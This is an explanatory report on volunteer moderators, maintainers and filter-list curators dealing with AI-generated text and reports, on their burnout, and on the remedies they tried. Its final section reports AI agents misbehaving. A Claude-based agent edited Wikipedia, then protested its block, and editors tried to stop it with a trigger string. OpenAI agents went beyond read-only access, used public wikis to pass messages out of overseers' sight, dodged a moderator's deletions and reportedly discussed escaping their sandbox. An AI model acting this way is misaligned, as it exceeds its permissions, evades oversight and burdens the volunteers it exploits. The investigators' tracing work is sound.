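Volunteers can delete whole articles in the same way if the person is the only significant contributor. An editor puts a notice on the article, and if nobody removes it within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the case meets the conditions and deletes the article. The administrator doesn't have to check the article's sources.

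This special route, called LLMPROD, also lets editors nominate an article again after Wikipedia's ordinary "proposed deletion" has failed. Editors can use the ordinary process only once per article, and anyone can stop it by removing the notice. Wiki Education's staff saw other editors do this for several articles whose AI-generated content was entirely made up.

Anyone can restore removed content, but they must first review all of it and its sources and fix any problems. If other editors object, the person restoring it must also get their agreement. An editor can ask for a deleted article to be returned, but must then do the same work soon afterwards. People who repeatedly restore bad text will probably face sanctions.

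In the example, if each of the 150 additions takes 20 minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours. Reverting them all at one minute each takes 2.5 hours, and if other editors want 15 of them back, checking those takes another 5. Because nobody checks the other 135, the total falls from 50 hours to 7.5, plus the time needed to establish the pattern.

This largely restores the balance of effort that AI upset. Adding unchecked text is still quick, but removing it now is too, and the slow work falls to someone who cares enough about the text to do it. Wikipedia already had a similar procedure for people who repeatedly copied text illegally.

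The main drawback is that accurate text is deleted along with the rest. A correct and useful addition about a little-known river may stay deleted because no one who would restore it is watching the page. The definition of "inactive" is also broad, covering anyone who has made five or fewer edits to articles in the past 30 days. Many occasional contributors would qualify, and they could return months later to find their work gone. Editors who notice such a mistake can restore the text, but someone would have to check a random sample of deletions to find out how common these mistakes are, as with bots' reverts.

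### How much AI text is there?

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, made an early estimate of AI-generated text using two detectors. They set each detector to wrongly flag about 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, and found a marked increase in flagged text among newer pages. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of AI text on Reddit, cites an analysis in which GPTZero, one of the two detectors, flagged over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles.

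Lebleu later worked with Pangram on a new estimate. Le Fil IA reports that Pangram's detector flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 5% because they come from a different detector and include drafts, many of which never become articles.

It would be easy to credit the fall to the new rules. But a detector's results depend on how much AI text it catches as well as on how much there is. With b, c and f as in the earlier formula for wrong flags (the base rate, the share of AI text caught and the share of human text wrongly flagged), and s for the share of all pages flagged,

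s = cb + f(1 − b), so b = (s − f) / (c − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) says that Elazar and Antoniak applied it to Pangram's results for scientific papers and argues for treating any detector score as a noisy measurement instead of a label.

Pangram flagged nothing that people had written before ChatGPT, so we can assume that its false positive rate, f, is 0. If it caught 80% of AI text in late 2025, then 20% flagged means that 25% of new pages were AI-generated. If people then switched to newer models and Pangram caught only 62% of their text, it would flag 15.5% of new pages, although the true share was still 25%. The whole fall in flagged pages could therefore have come from Pangram missing more AI text. Lebleu doesn't know whether the rules or the newer models caused the fall.

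The timing also makes the ban an unlikely cause, since editors accepted it only on 20 March. The August and November 2025 rules could have helped, or they could have led people to disguise AI text better, which would lower the measured share without improving the encyclopedia.

Lebleu regards the estimate as a very cautious minimum because Pangram did not mistake old human writing for AI output. That is reasonable as long as people still write as they did before 2022. Some research suggests that people are picking up habits from chatbots, and if so, the detector may begin to flag text they wrote themselves.

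### False accusations

The AI Cleanup guide cites research in which people who used LLMs heavily could tell whether an article was AI-generated about 90% of the time. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has "probably falsely accused one editor". If the expert is right 90% of the time about both human and AI text, that is correct only when about half of the pages they check are AI-generated. If 20% of the pages are AI-generated, 31% of the tags will be wrong, and if 5% are, 68% of the tags will be wrong.

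Volunteers search for suspicious phrases before judging pages, so probably a larger share of the pages they examine is AI-generated than in a random sample, and fewer of their tags are wrong. People who rarely use LLMs do only slightly better than chance at recognizing AI-generated text, so their sense that something "sounds like ChatGPT" is poor evidence.

The guide therefore tells volunteers never to accuse someone on a detector's result alone. Even when a detector correctly identifies AI text, the person who posted it may not have generated it. Pangram flagged several of Wiki Education's participants who had copied a section from an existing article to practise on, because another editor had used AI to write that section. It also wrongly flagged bibliographies and outlines, until the organisation switched off alerts for those exercises and began sending Pangram only the prose.

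People wrongly accused of using a chatbot may find it hard to clear their names, because they usually have no way to prove that they didn't use one. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were wrongly accused over an article they had mostly written. The Arbitration Committee and the Wikimedia Foundation both rejected their complaints. This is only the editor's side of an unresolved dispute.

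People accused of using AI can show that their text is accurate. When students insisted that they had written flagged text themselves, Wiki Education let it back into Wikipedia if the instructor vouched for it and could find each fact in the cited source. Similarly, under the rule on presumptive removal, anyone who restores text has to check it but doesn't have to establish who wrote it. Checking accuracy is fairer than arguing about style, but a wrongly accused person still has to do the work.

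### Will the signs of AI writing last?

The phrases that first helped volunteers spot AI text have become less useful. Text full of "delve" and "stands as a testament" usually dates from 2023 or early 2024. By 2025, volunteers were looking more at structure, such as constant groups of three, and at how many signs appeared together. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, older models praised their subjects openly, while newer ones do it more subtly. Newer chatbots are also more likely to list the newspapers that have covered a subject, or to attribute a vague opinion to a named critic who may never have expressed it.

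The list of signs is public, so people can use it to disguise AI text, and many websites offer to "humanize" text for them. Well-meaning editors can also disguise AI text by accident if they only tidy up the wording. The advice page warns against this because it leaves any false claims in place and makes them harder to find.

Behaviour is harder to disguise by rewording. Le Fil IA gives the example of someone who posts five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes. But a person can avoid this pattern by waiting between posts.

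Unsupported citations have been the most lasting sign of AI text so far. Chatbots that search the web invent fewer sources than before, but they often misreport what real ones contain. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes a September 2026 panel at which Sage Ross, the organisation's technology chief, said that AI "usually completely breaks down" when it has to link a specific claim to a specific source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found unsupported text in every student passage that Pangram flagged. Neither comment rules out the possibility that Pangram missed good AI text.

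Software may make source checks faster. One member of AI Cleanup has built a program that uses an LLM to compare claims with their references. It makes mistakes, but it can flag obvious mismatches for a volunteer to confirm. The Wikimedia Foundation is also developing Paste Check, which detects text pasted from certain chatbots.

Chatbots could also check their own citations before answering. If they do this well, volunteers will lose their best sign of AI writing, but the text will be more accurate, which will weaken the practical case for the ban. Some editors would still want the ban. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans".

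Other language editions may not be able to copy what the English Wikipedia has done. The Chinese edition has started its own pages for this work, but 林 found that some were still placeholders or in preparation.

### Moderators on Reddit

Reddit's volunteer moderators have to identify AI text too, but most posts there don't cite sources that a moderator could check. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 of these moderators in the summer of 2023 for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). All 15 moderated communities that restrict AI content, so they were more worried about it than a typical moderator. The researchers also collected the rules of Reddit's communities and found that 4% of all communities, and 20% of the largest 1%, had a rule about AI.

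Twelve of the moderators looked for patterns in a post's content, and six checked the account's history for signs such as a sudden change in writing style. Six pasted posts into AI detectors, although most who used automated tools knew the tools were unreliable. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a community for short fiction, found that one detector flagged every poem.

Three moderators said AI had increased their workload. One from r/AskHistorians, where people answer questions about history, explained that AI text is quick to post and "a lot slower for people to assess". Maintainers of curl had the same trouble with AI-generated bug reports. Moderators also took time to avoid false accusations, sometimes watching an account for a while before banning it.

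Most of the moderators were confident that they could recognise AI text, but they had little reason to be, because a moderator who removes a post rarely finds out whether AI wrote it. Lloyd and colleagues cite research showing that some detectors are biased against people who aren't native English speakers, and they suspect that moderators' own methods have similar biases.

False accusations are more likely when few posts are AI-generated. *Machines in the Crowd?* cites an estimate that about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-generated. At that rate, if a moderator judged every post and was right 90% of the time, 81% of their accusations would be false. Moderators who examine only suspicious posts should do better.

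Seven moderators thought people posted less AI text once there was a rule against it, though nobody checked this independently. As on Wikipedia, a rule mostly affects people who are willing to follow it. Members of r/CryptoCurrency first allowed AI text if writers disclosed it, but many writers didn't, and the community voted to ban it. When a bot using ChatGPT attacked r/AskHistorians, the moderators needed help from Reddit's paid staff.

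A ban can also drive away useful contributions. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which found that the number and quality of questions and answers fell after a ban on generative AI. Reddit's communities can choose their own rules. Moderators of r/changemyview, a debating community, were willing to accept a person's own argument polished by ChatGPT, while r/WritingPrompts banned AI completely.

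The interviews took place less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, when AI text was easier to recognise. Moderators who relied on clumsy wording to spot it probably miss more now.

### Lists of AI-made websites

Once volunteers have judged a whole website, they can apply that judgement to every later link to it, as with a filter rule. If people keep citing an obscure site that publishes only AI text, Wikipedia's volunteers can ask to have it added to the spam blacklist, which stops editors from adding links to it. If a site mixes human and AI work, editors discuss its reliability on a public noticeboard, where they have reassessed several established outlets after those outlets began using AI.

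The largest list in these cases comes from professional journalists at the French news outlet Next. They have identified nearly 20,000 French-language news sites that they consider mostly AI-generated, up from 1,000 in January 2025, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), a joint article by Wikimédia France and Next. They judge the sites by eye. Their free browser extension warns people who visit a listed site, and readers have used it to report more than 5,000 sites they suspect are AI-generated. By April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population was visiting at least one of the 250 most popular sites of this kind, up from 25% six months earlier.

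LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 references and footnotes in Wikipedia come from 2,187 of the listed sites, an average of about 14 per site. Volunteers who accept Next's judgement of a site can deal with all the references to it together, but they still have to find a better source for each claim or remove it. In November 2026, Wikimédia France and Next announced that they were working together on a moderation tool for this purpose.

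The list's accuracy has been checked once. In 2025 Next gave Wikipedia's editors a list of just over 800 sites that articles had cited, and the editors found no false positives. If they checked all 800, the true error rate for sites cited on Wikipedia is probably below 0.4%. But the list is now about 25 times as long, and sites that nobody has cited on Wikipedia may be harder to judge. The check also couldn't measure how many AI-made sites Next had missed.

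A publisher who objects to being on the list has to persuade Next, just as a blocked advertiser has to persuade EasyList's maintainers. Next competes with the listed sites for readers, so it has a commercial interest in warning people away from them. Wikipedia's editors don't have that interest. They can overrule Next about which sources to allow in the encyclopedia, but not about which sites trigger the extension's warning.

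## Why do volunteers burn out, and what keeps them?

The review-capacity calculation assumes a fixed number of volunteers, but volunteers can leave. They burn out from overwork, from conflict and abuse, from feeling that they can't beat a richer opponent, and from having to cover costs such as hosting. These problems need different remedies. For example, recruiting more people spreads the work but also creates more opportunities for conflict among volunteers.

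### Quarrels and lack of time

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, surveyed volunteer moderators of Facebook groups and subreddits (communities on Reddit). They traced moderators' distress to struggles with other moderators, harmful behaviour by team leaders and a lack of time, and found that this distress was related to their reasons for quitting. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) gives lack of time and struggles with colleagues as the two main reasons.

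Moderators also face abuse from the people they moderate. The same paper cites research in which complaints to Reddit moderators frequently included "profanity, racist slurs, and threats of violence". But disturbing material seems to drive out fewer volunteers than one might expect. Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026), in *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, conclude from earlier research that volunteers frequently quit over conflict, burnout and unsupportive leaders, whereas paid moderators suffer more from traumatic content. In interviews for *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025), teenage moderators on the chat service Discord most often mentioned difficulty managing their time and energy, followed by harmful content.

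This research relies on people's own accounts, and a survey can't show that quarrels caused anyone to leave, because people who are already exhausted may quarrel more. Still, the findings suggest that software for hiding toxic posts would leave much of the problem unsolved. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues recommend helping moderators resolve conflicts with each other.

### A few people do most of the work

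In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) estimated how much time Reddit's moderators spend moderating. They collected private logs of more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people in 126 subreddits. The logs record when each action ended but not when it began, so they estimated its length as the time since the same moderator's previous action. They treated any gap longer than 60 seconds as a break. For the first action after a break, they used the time that moderator typically spent on that type of action.

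They then used a statistical model to extend the results to 21,522 active moderators across Reddit, and estimated that these moderators worked a combined 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, the median rate that US freelancers charged for similar work, this comes to the $3.4 million a year that *The Gray Area* cites. But at the median rate in the Philippines, where many social media companies employ moderators, the same hours are worth $1 million.

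Moderators share the work very unevenly, which may explain burnout even though those 466 hours would fill the working day of only about 59 full-time employees. In the sample, the median moderator spent 10 seconds a day on logged actions, while the busiest tenth spent between 3 and 40 minutes each and did 68% of the work. A subreddit can lose most of its review capacity if one or two of those people leave.

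The estimate is also a minimum, because the logs don't record time spent answering users' messages, debating decisions with colleagues or programming bots. Answering messages and debating decisions are the tasks most likely to expose moderators to the abuse and quarrels that wear them down. Li and colleagues also doubt that Reddit could replace its volunteers with paid staff, because the volunteers know their communities so well.

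### More good reports, more work

The clearest figures on how AI has affected volunteers' workload come from curl, the free data-transfer program. In slides from the period when false AI reports were a problem, Stenberg estimated that they made up 30–70% of submissions, though the exact rate was hard to assess. The nature of the reports changed in March 2026, after the project stopped paying rewards. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April false AI reports were no longer a problem and the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, roughly its 2024 level. By late May, however, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a Stenberg post quoted by Willison (2026).

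The table shows roughly what these rates mean over a period in which curl would have received 100 reports at its 2024 rate. It assumes each report takes an hour and a half of combined work, which is at the low end of Stenberg's estimates.

| Period | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | about 15 | 150 |
| 2025, at the lowest share of genuine reports | 200–250 | fewer than 13 | 300–375 |
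| Spring 2026 | 400–500 | 60–80 | 600–750 |

People using AI were therefore finding four or five times as many real flaws as reporters had found in 2024. This is good for curl's users, but the maintainers had to spend four or five times as long reviewing reports and also had to fix the flaws. In mid-April they had three confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. By 12 June they had eighteen, five more than the week before, and nothing in Stenberg's weekly email suggested a slowdown.

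Stenberg wrote in May of working more than ever, "but the flood keeps coming". Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about the hours for the first time. Better reports may be harder on a conscientious maintainer than junk, because the team can close and forget a false report once it recognises it, but a real flaw in a program on billions of devices puts other people at risk until someone fixes it.

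### Giving up on Facebook's adverts

In August 2026 uBlock Origin's team stopped trying to block adverts on Facebook. AfterDawn's *uBlock Origin gives up* (2026) explains that Facebook loads adverts from its own servers. A rule that blocked those servers would block Facebook too.

Volunteers therefore had to recognise each advert on the page, usually by its "Sponsored" label. *ALL facebook.com issues*, a long discussion among volunteers and users of uBlock Origin, describes how Facebook disguised that label. The company scattered invisible letters through it, so that people saw "Sponsored" but the page's code contained "SpSonSsoSredS". For a few months, volunteers could use that string to find adverts. Facebook then added the same string, entirely invisible, to ordinary posts, so a rule that searched for it would also have hidden posts from friends.

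The fixes caused new problems. One rule hid every post and left only the comments and reactions. Another seemed to make Facebook reload posts endlessly. Volunteers later found a rule that worked in every language, because it looked for an advert's identification number in the data that Facebook sent to the browser. By May 2024, users were reporting adverts again. Yuki2718, one of EasyList's four maintainers, was among the people answering them.

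In a Reddit post titled "About disgusting Facebook devs", the uBlock Origin team announced that it was giving up on blocking Facebook ads. The team said that Facebook had countered each fix and that a team so small could not keep up with a company of Meta's size (Brinkmann, 2026, *uBlock Origin gives up on playing whac-a-mole with Facebook ads*). Brinkmann knew of no other major ad blocker that had conceded like this. The team invited anyone who still wanted the challenge to take it on.

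Snyder and colleagues expected costs and broken pages to deter most advertisers from evading filter lists, but these are less of a problem for Facebook because it writes the site's code, sells the adverts and has plenty of engineers. A filter list normally lets one volunteer's rule work for millions of people, but one change by Facebook can undo that rule for all of them at once, and the volunteer has to start again. A large backlog can also be exhausting, but volunteers can at least see it shrink.

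### Who pays to deliver a free file?

EasyList's maintainers needed money or a generous host, rather than extra judgement, to handle the surge in downloads from India. Traffic had been a couple of terabytes a day before the surge. During it, the list, a fairly small text file, took about five minutes to download.

AdGuard suspected faulty browsers because it had suffered a similar flood the year before. An open-source Android browser, apparently abandoned by its developers, tried to update its filter lists every time it started and could do so even in the background. Other browsers popular in India had copied its code. AdGuard contacted the developers of two of them, but the problem got worse.

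The maintainers had few good options. They could have moved the file to a new address, but this would have disrupted hundreds or perhaps thousands of projects, and the faulty browsers might have started using the new address too. AdGuard thought raising donations for hosting would be "easier said than done". Even refusing the downloads uses bandwidth. AdGuard blocked the faulty apps from its own servers and still had to send them about 100 terabytes of "Access Denied" pages a month.

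Cloudflare's help solved EasyList's immediate problem but left the volunteers dependent on its goodwill. The problem had not affected AdGuard's users because the company keeps its own copies of the lists. If other companies that profit from EasyList did the same, the volunteers would have less traffic to handle.

### How protecting a project can shrink it

A project loses some volunteers every year however well it treats them, so it also needs newcomers. In 2013, Halfaker and colleagues linked the fall in Wikipedia's newcomer retention to stricter quality control and automated tools. Editors had adopted these measures to cope with the site's rapid growth, but the measures may also have turned away well-meaning newcomers who might have become patrollers.

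In an invented example, 1,000 well-meaning newcomers join a wiki each month, 2% of them become regular volunteers, and regulars stay for 50 months on average. The wiki then settles at 1,000 regulars:

1,000 newcomers × 0.02 × 50 months = 1,000 regulars.

Suppose that a stricter filter removes more vandalism but also reverts more honest first edits, so that only 1.5% of newcomers stay. If 2% of regulars leave each month, the wiki will eventually shrink to 750 regulars, but it will still have about 946 after a year. The editors who chose the filter therefore see less vandalism immediately and hardly notice the loss of regulars. As the group shrinks, the remaining regulars have less time to check borderline edits or help beginners, which makes an even stricter filter attractive. That filter can drive away more of the newcomers who would have replaced the regulars who left.

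A 2026 study by Asikin-Garmager and colleagues, all at the Wikimedia Foundation, supports part of this account. They examined administrator records since 2018 from 284 language editions, interviewed 12 current and former administrators, and surveyed more than 800 current administrators and over 2,000 editors who met the formal requirements for the role. Over half of all editions had gained administrators, but almost two-thirds of the most active editions had lost them. The declines happened because editions recruited too few replacements, not because administrators were leaving at an unusual rate.

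This doesn't test whether automated rejection caused the shortage. An editor who qualifies to become an administrator has already stayed past those early months, and the barriers that Asikin-Garmager and colleagues identified come later. Many qualified editors knew little about the role or had no interest in it, the requirements were unclear, and candidates faced a stressful public selection. The researchers consider it likely that stricter screening of newcomers contributed to the decline in active editors, but only plausible that it increased administrators' workload. To test the link directly, a wiki could randomly assign some borderline first edits to a person instead of a bot and compare how many newcomers stayed in each group.

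AI-written contributions may also weaken recruitment if beginners learn less from making them. In July 2026, members of a mailing list for the programming language Haskell debated a draft policy on AI-written code. The draft warned that such code contains different mistakes from human code while often looking very similar at first glance. One contributor asked for evidence. Wolfgang (2026) defended the warning as a matter of experience and judgement, and worried that people who let AI improve their writing don't learn to write better. Neither of them offered figures. If relying on AI also keeps beginners from becoming better programmers, maintainers could take as long as before to correct beginners' code but train fewer people who can later take over.

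### Which remedies have worked?

Making people do a little work before they take up a volunteer's time has produced some of the best results. *AppealMod* (2023) describes a system that asks Reddit users who appeal a ban for more information before a moderator sees the appeal. In a four-month randomised experiment in a subreddit with more than 29 million users, moderators had to look at only 30% of the appeals and at fewer than 10% of those with toxic wording. They granted about as many appeals as in the control group, so the extra step doesn't seem to have put off many people with a good case. But the experiment took place before AI agents were common. An agent can fill in the form as easily as it writes the appeal, in which case the extra step mainly slows down honest people.

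Curl had less success with barriers. It began asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming deterred some people but not enough. Ending the rewards worked better against false reports but could not stop people from using better AI tools to find real faults.

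Pay has a mixed record at curl. Stenberg's full-time job gives the project far more hours than most volunteers could spare, but it didn't prevent overwork. Money can also go to the wrong people, as it did when curl paid for reports but left most of its reviewers unpaid. Money probably helps most with tasks that volunteers don't need to do themselves, such as hosting. Li and colleagues suggest that Reddit's moderators cite the value of their labour to argue for better software, with the company matching each hour of moderation with an hour of engineering.

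Rotation helps individuals more than the group, because someone else still has to do the work they leave behind. Some senior moderators on Discord found balance by moving to roles that took less time and energy, and younger ones hoped to do the same. Pleasant breaks don't seem to be enough either. In an experiment summarised in the US National Science Foundation's research repository, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, and some saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during their breaks. The longer people had worked as moderators, the worse the task made them feel, and this probably cancelled most of the benefit of the pictures.

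Volunteers can also refuse some of the work immediately, without anyone's permission. uBlock Origin's team did this with Facebook, and curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Wikipedia's editors refuse a narrower task when they remove an AI user's edits without checking each one. Other people are worse off each time. A Facebook user who sees more adverts loses little, but a security flaw that nobody reviews for a month could do serious damage. It is therefore harder for volunteers to protect themselves this way when their work is important.

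AI saves volunteers the most work when it completes a task and leaves few mistakes to correct, as ClueBot NG does with obvious vandalism. At curl, AI mostly changes the work volunteers do. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI scanner that produced 45 findings about the program. Five were real vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. In total, 41 of the 45 findings were useful, a much better rate than for ordinary reports in 2026, of which about 15% described vulnerabilities and 43% bugs. But the scanner only searched for faults, and the maintainers still had to check every finding and make the repairs.

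That extra work may be temporary, but the maintainers have to keep going until it eases. Unlike vandalism, which can recur on the same article every day, a flaw in a program stays fixed once someone has repaired it properly. AI tools could eventually find most of curl's old flaws, and reports would then fall unless programmers kept adding new ones.

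## Can volunteers notice and stop AI agents?

Somebody reads the reports sent to curl, but an AI agent can work for weeks on pages that hardly anyone visits. In the cases that became public between 2025 and October 2026, volunteers caught some AI accounts within days, mistook others for ordinary spammers and missed some altogether.

### Two agents on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing the English Wikipedia, mainly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. Its articles included "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. *TomWikiAssist*, a post on the blog The Wikipedian, calls "Long Bets" a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. But patrollers look at every new article, and on 6 March they flagged the writing as AI-generated.

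The account soon replied that it was an agent. Its operator had built it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act on its own. Wikipedia already had a guideline against generating new articles with a language model, so editors didn't need a new rule. One of them posted a string of characters designed to stop Claude by triggering its safety features, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked the account.

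Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what the account had been for. Wikipedia usually lets blocked accounts edit their own talk pages, and the agent answered at length the next day, naming a person as its operator. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. Instead, the agent posted a complaint about that editor's conduct, calling the string harassment and objecting to the word "clanker", an insult for robots. After that, the agent lost access to its talk page too. The editor it had accused searched the public record of changes to the agent's code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

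The agent posted more complaints on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Gizmodo, its operator, Jacobs, admitted to 404 Media that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience, although the posts read as if the agent had decided by itself to protest. Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who ran the agent.

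Readers of the blog could not tell how much of it was the operator's idea, and some editors wondered whether a person was pretending to be an agent. One replied that Wikipedia should respond the same way in either case. That is true for blocking an account, but holding someone responsible for the damage requires knowing who is behind the account. The agent could have named the wrong person, and editors could not freely investigate the name in public because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's identity.

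On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on a noticeboard for administrators. It had made AI-generated edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and not said that it was an agent. It used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The account stopped editing, and Wikipedia blocked it. Nobody publicly identified its operator.

In TomWikiAssist's case, the patrollers recognised a chatbot's prose and only afterwards learned that no person was directing each edit. HermeneuticMind's edits also gave it away. An agent that writes better, or changes only a few words at a time, might not attract attention. It could also edit at a person's pace, so The Wikipedian doubts that a rule against fast, "bot-like" editing would catch it. In a discussion about agents, one editor bet that any participant could run one on Wikipedia undetected.

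Two quick catches are therefore weak evidence of how many agents Wikipedia's volunteers miss. To measure that, somebody would have to release agents secretly and count how many the volunteers found. Researchers did something similar on Reddit, which infuriated the volunteers there.

### Four months on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds in a real debate. From November 2024 to March 2025, their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

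The community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments, but its volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told members on 26 April. The researchers said that a person had checked each comment before posting it, so these accounts were less independent than TomWikiAssist.

The 1,700 comments were hard for moderators to notice because they averaged only about 14 a day over four months, in a community with millions of members. Moderators also have no practical way to check whether a stranger's personal story is true. Reddit said afterwards that it had detected many of the fake accounts. It may have caught what the moderators missed because a platform can compare technical details about accounts that its volunteer moderators never see.

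### A wiki with one moderator

Odd activity was much easier to notice on DseWiki, a nearly dormant programmers' wiki founded in 2001 and hosted by Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria. Agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May 2026. The moderator noticed on 2 June, nine days later, and began to clean up (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

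The volume then rose sharply, to about 13,000 agent edits in the week from 16 June. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for weeks, at most about 100 a day, while around 400 new ones appeared. The agents created about 4,584 pages in all, compared with the 2,640 that people had written in the wiki's 25 years. Even at 100 a day, the moderator would have needed 46 days to delete the agents' pages.

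The agents also replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and it had to be restored each time. Once agents saw that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they gave their backup pages names beginning with "ZZZ". Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents had signed their posts with about 3,700 different names, so blocking individual users would hardly have helped.

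The moderator noticed the posts fairly quickly for such a quiet site, but they looked like link spam, which moderators normally delete. The agents were actually working on timed research questions. OpenAI had meant them only to read the web, but they found sites where they could leave text and used those sites to pass answers to each other. Someone had to read many of the messages together to work this out.

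The posting stopped on 22 June. A computer at an OpenAI address had visited DseWiki for the first time the day before, according to a chronology by Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, which Cornelißen summarises in *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026). The researchers who uncovered the episode believe that OpenAI's staff found the posts and shut the agents down. The timing could be a coincidence, since the agents might have finished their task. A last burst of edits also came on 1 and 2 July. Still, OpenAI's intervention is the most likely explanation, and nothing suggests that the moderator's deletions stopped the agents.

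OpenAI then said nothing in public about the wiki for ten weeks. On 31 August it answered questions from members of the US Congress about another incident, in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeGraff found only one footnote in the three-page reply that might refer to the wiki. The footnote mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without naming any site.

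Leitner ended open editing on DseWiki on 4 September, the day the story became public. Anyone who wants to edit now has to ask for a password. Doing this in early June would probably have kept the agents off that wiki, though it would not have stopped them from using other sites. It is one of the few effective measures a volunteer can take alone, but it also shuts out programmers who stop by to fix a mistake.

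### How outsiders worked out what had happened

Four independent researchers explained the posts: Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. After the Hugging Face break-in became public in July, they began looking for other signs of agents on the internet. They asked an AI model from another company what kinds of site agents might be able to write on, and its suggestions included early wikis. They found DseWiki in late August.

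News reports of their findings give several different totals, mainly because the totals cover different sets of edits.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 | Posts on all six wikis in the first report, 11 May to 2 July |
| About 17,000 | Suspected agent edits on DseWiki |
| More than 15,000 | Reuters' figure for DseWiki |
| 14,666 | Edits in the data that the researchers published |
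| 13,403 | The part of those data that comes from DseWiki |

The figure of 17,000 comes from eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, and Cornelißen explains most of the others. Ars Technica's summary attributes all 18,000 posts to DseWiki, apparently by mistake. The remaining numbers are reasonably consistent. Subtracting DseWiki's edits from the total leaves about 1,000 on the other five wikis in the researchers' rounded estimates and 1,263 in the published data. Anyone can check the published edits, which make up about four-fifths of the suspected edits on DseWiki, but readers have to trust the researchers for the rest.

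None of the clues that pointed to OpenAI was conclusive alone. About 98.5% of the suspected DseWiki edits came from Microsoft's cloud, but many companies rent computers there. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link with OpenAI, but anyone can use a name like "OpenAIResearcher". The researchers also found traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. This traffic and the visits from OpenAI's own addresses made a strong case, and OpenAI confirmed after publication that the agents were its own.

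Even so, the researchers had only the posts, without the agents' reasoning (the text a model generates while working through a task), which OpenAI held. Ars Technica reports that the researchers had to make educated guesses about some of what the agents had done.

### The search spreads

Within hours of the report's publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given its data to an AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases. Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on Discord. By 10 September the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these sites had only a handful of posts, and many of the finds had no independent confirmation.

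In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman compared the work of six investigators or groups. Many matched strings of text on DseWiki with identical strings posted elsewhere at about the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

One match came from a link shortener at Vanderbilt University, a service that turns long web addresses into short ones. Its public statistics showed that a link created in 2011 received about one visit every two days for fifteen years, then 54,250 visits on 18 June 2026. DeGraff found that 391 of the addresses recorded on the statistics page also appeared, character for character, in the agents' wiki posts. This is much stronger evidence than a similar username, because two unrelated groups would be very unlikely to produce so many identical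 addresses.

The investigators disagreed about the number of sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 beyond those in the first report. Von Arx's group counted 23, and its public list had 30 entries on 10 September, including DseWiki and some contributed by other people. More than half of the entries were wikis. Von Arx said, "We have no idea how much is out there." Reuters could not verify each claim, but everyone its reporters spoke to agreed that there were more than ten sites.

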